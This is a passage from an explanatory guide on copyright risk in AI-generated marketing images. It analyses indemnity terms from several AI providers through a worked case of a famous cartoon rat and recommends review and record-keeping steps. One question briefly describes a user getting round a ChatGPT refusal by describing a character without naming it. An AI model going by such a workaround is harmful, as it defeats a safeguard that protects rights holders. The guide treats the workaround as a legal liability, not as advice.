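2. **Should the firm have recognised the character?** The manager did not name the film, which helps. But the contract excludes output that the customer should have known was likely to infringe, and OpenAI could argue that anyone who markets kitchen equipment would recognise the world's most famous cartoon chef. The claim is safer for an obscure character than for a famous one.
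3. **Did the manager work around a safeguard?** If ChatGPT first refused to draw the hero of *Ratatouille* and the manager then described him without the name, the log would show both an ignored restriction and knowledge of the character.
4. **Did the firm have the right to use its input?** If the manager uploaded a still from the film as a guide, the firm would lose the indemnity unless it had permission to use the still.
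5. **Did anyone change the picture?** A designer recoloured the hat and placed the rat in a page made with another company's software. The exclusion covers output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere.
6. **What does Disney claim?** OpenAI's promise could cover the copyright claim but not a trade mark claim over the same picture.

The fifth question could defeat almost any claim from a marketing department. Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion removes cover once the picture is edited for a brochure, and few firms print the file exactly as ChatGPT delivers it. The firm could argue that the exclusion should apply only where the change caused the infringement, because making the hat green did not make the rat look like Pixar's. Anthropic's wording is closer to that position, but OpenAI's has no such limit. Under Microsoft's terms, recolouring the hat would not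 by itself remove cover, although the second question would still apply.

On these facts, the firm should not count on OpenAI to pay. Its claim would be strongest if it had an Enterprise account, did not refer to the film in its prompt, and printed the picture unchanged, but even then the character's fame could defeat the claim. An indemnity for third-party claims also would not normally cover the cost of destroying the brochures and printing new ones.

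### Checks before publication

A firm can reduce the risk most cheaply after generating content but before publishing it. The effort should depend on how the content will be used, since a picture in an internal slide deck reaches few people, while one on an oven's packaging may be on sale for years.

An editor can check text by searching the web for a few distinctive phrases in quotation marks or by using a plagiarism checker. A reverse image search finds close matches for pictures online. These checks cannot show that a work is non-infringing, because they miss unindexed books and newly drawn versions of a character.

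People are better at noticing a character. The reviewer should be someone who did not write the prompt, because the person who asked for a generic rat expects to see one. It takes a minute to show the picture to three or four colleagues and ask whether it reminds them of anything. If two of them name the same film, the firm should discard the picture, because it may infringe and the firm could no longer argue that it had no reason to know. Any rat in a kitchen may bring *Ratatouille* to mind, so reviewers should focus on the face, colours and proportions to avoid rejecting pictures too readily.

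The firm should keep the prompt, date, account, model name and original output, along with a note of later edits. These records can show that nobody asked for a protected work and that the firm met the conditions of its indemnity. They can also help the other side, since a prompt for "something like the Pixar rat" would be strong evidence of copying. Staff should therefore describe what the picture needs to convey and leave out the names of living artists, films and characters.

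Another option is to use a model whose developer licensed its training material. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator mainly on its own stock library and on works out of copyright, and offers some business customers an indemnity. In music, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026, as Reed Smith and Bristows both report. Licensing addresses the claim that the developer had no right to train on the works. It also makes infringing output less likely but does not rule it out, because a stock library can contain pictures that copy a character. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of the images used to train Firefly came from AI generators, including Midjourney.

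If a copyright owner sends a letter of complaint, the firm should stop using the picture at once and notify the provider before responding to the substance of the complaint. Indemnities usually require prompt notice and let the provider control the defence. Google's terms also withdraw cover for output that a customer keeps using after the owner complains.
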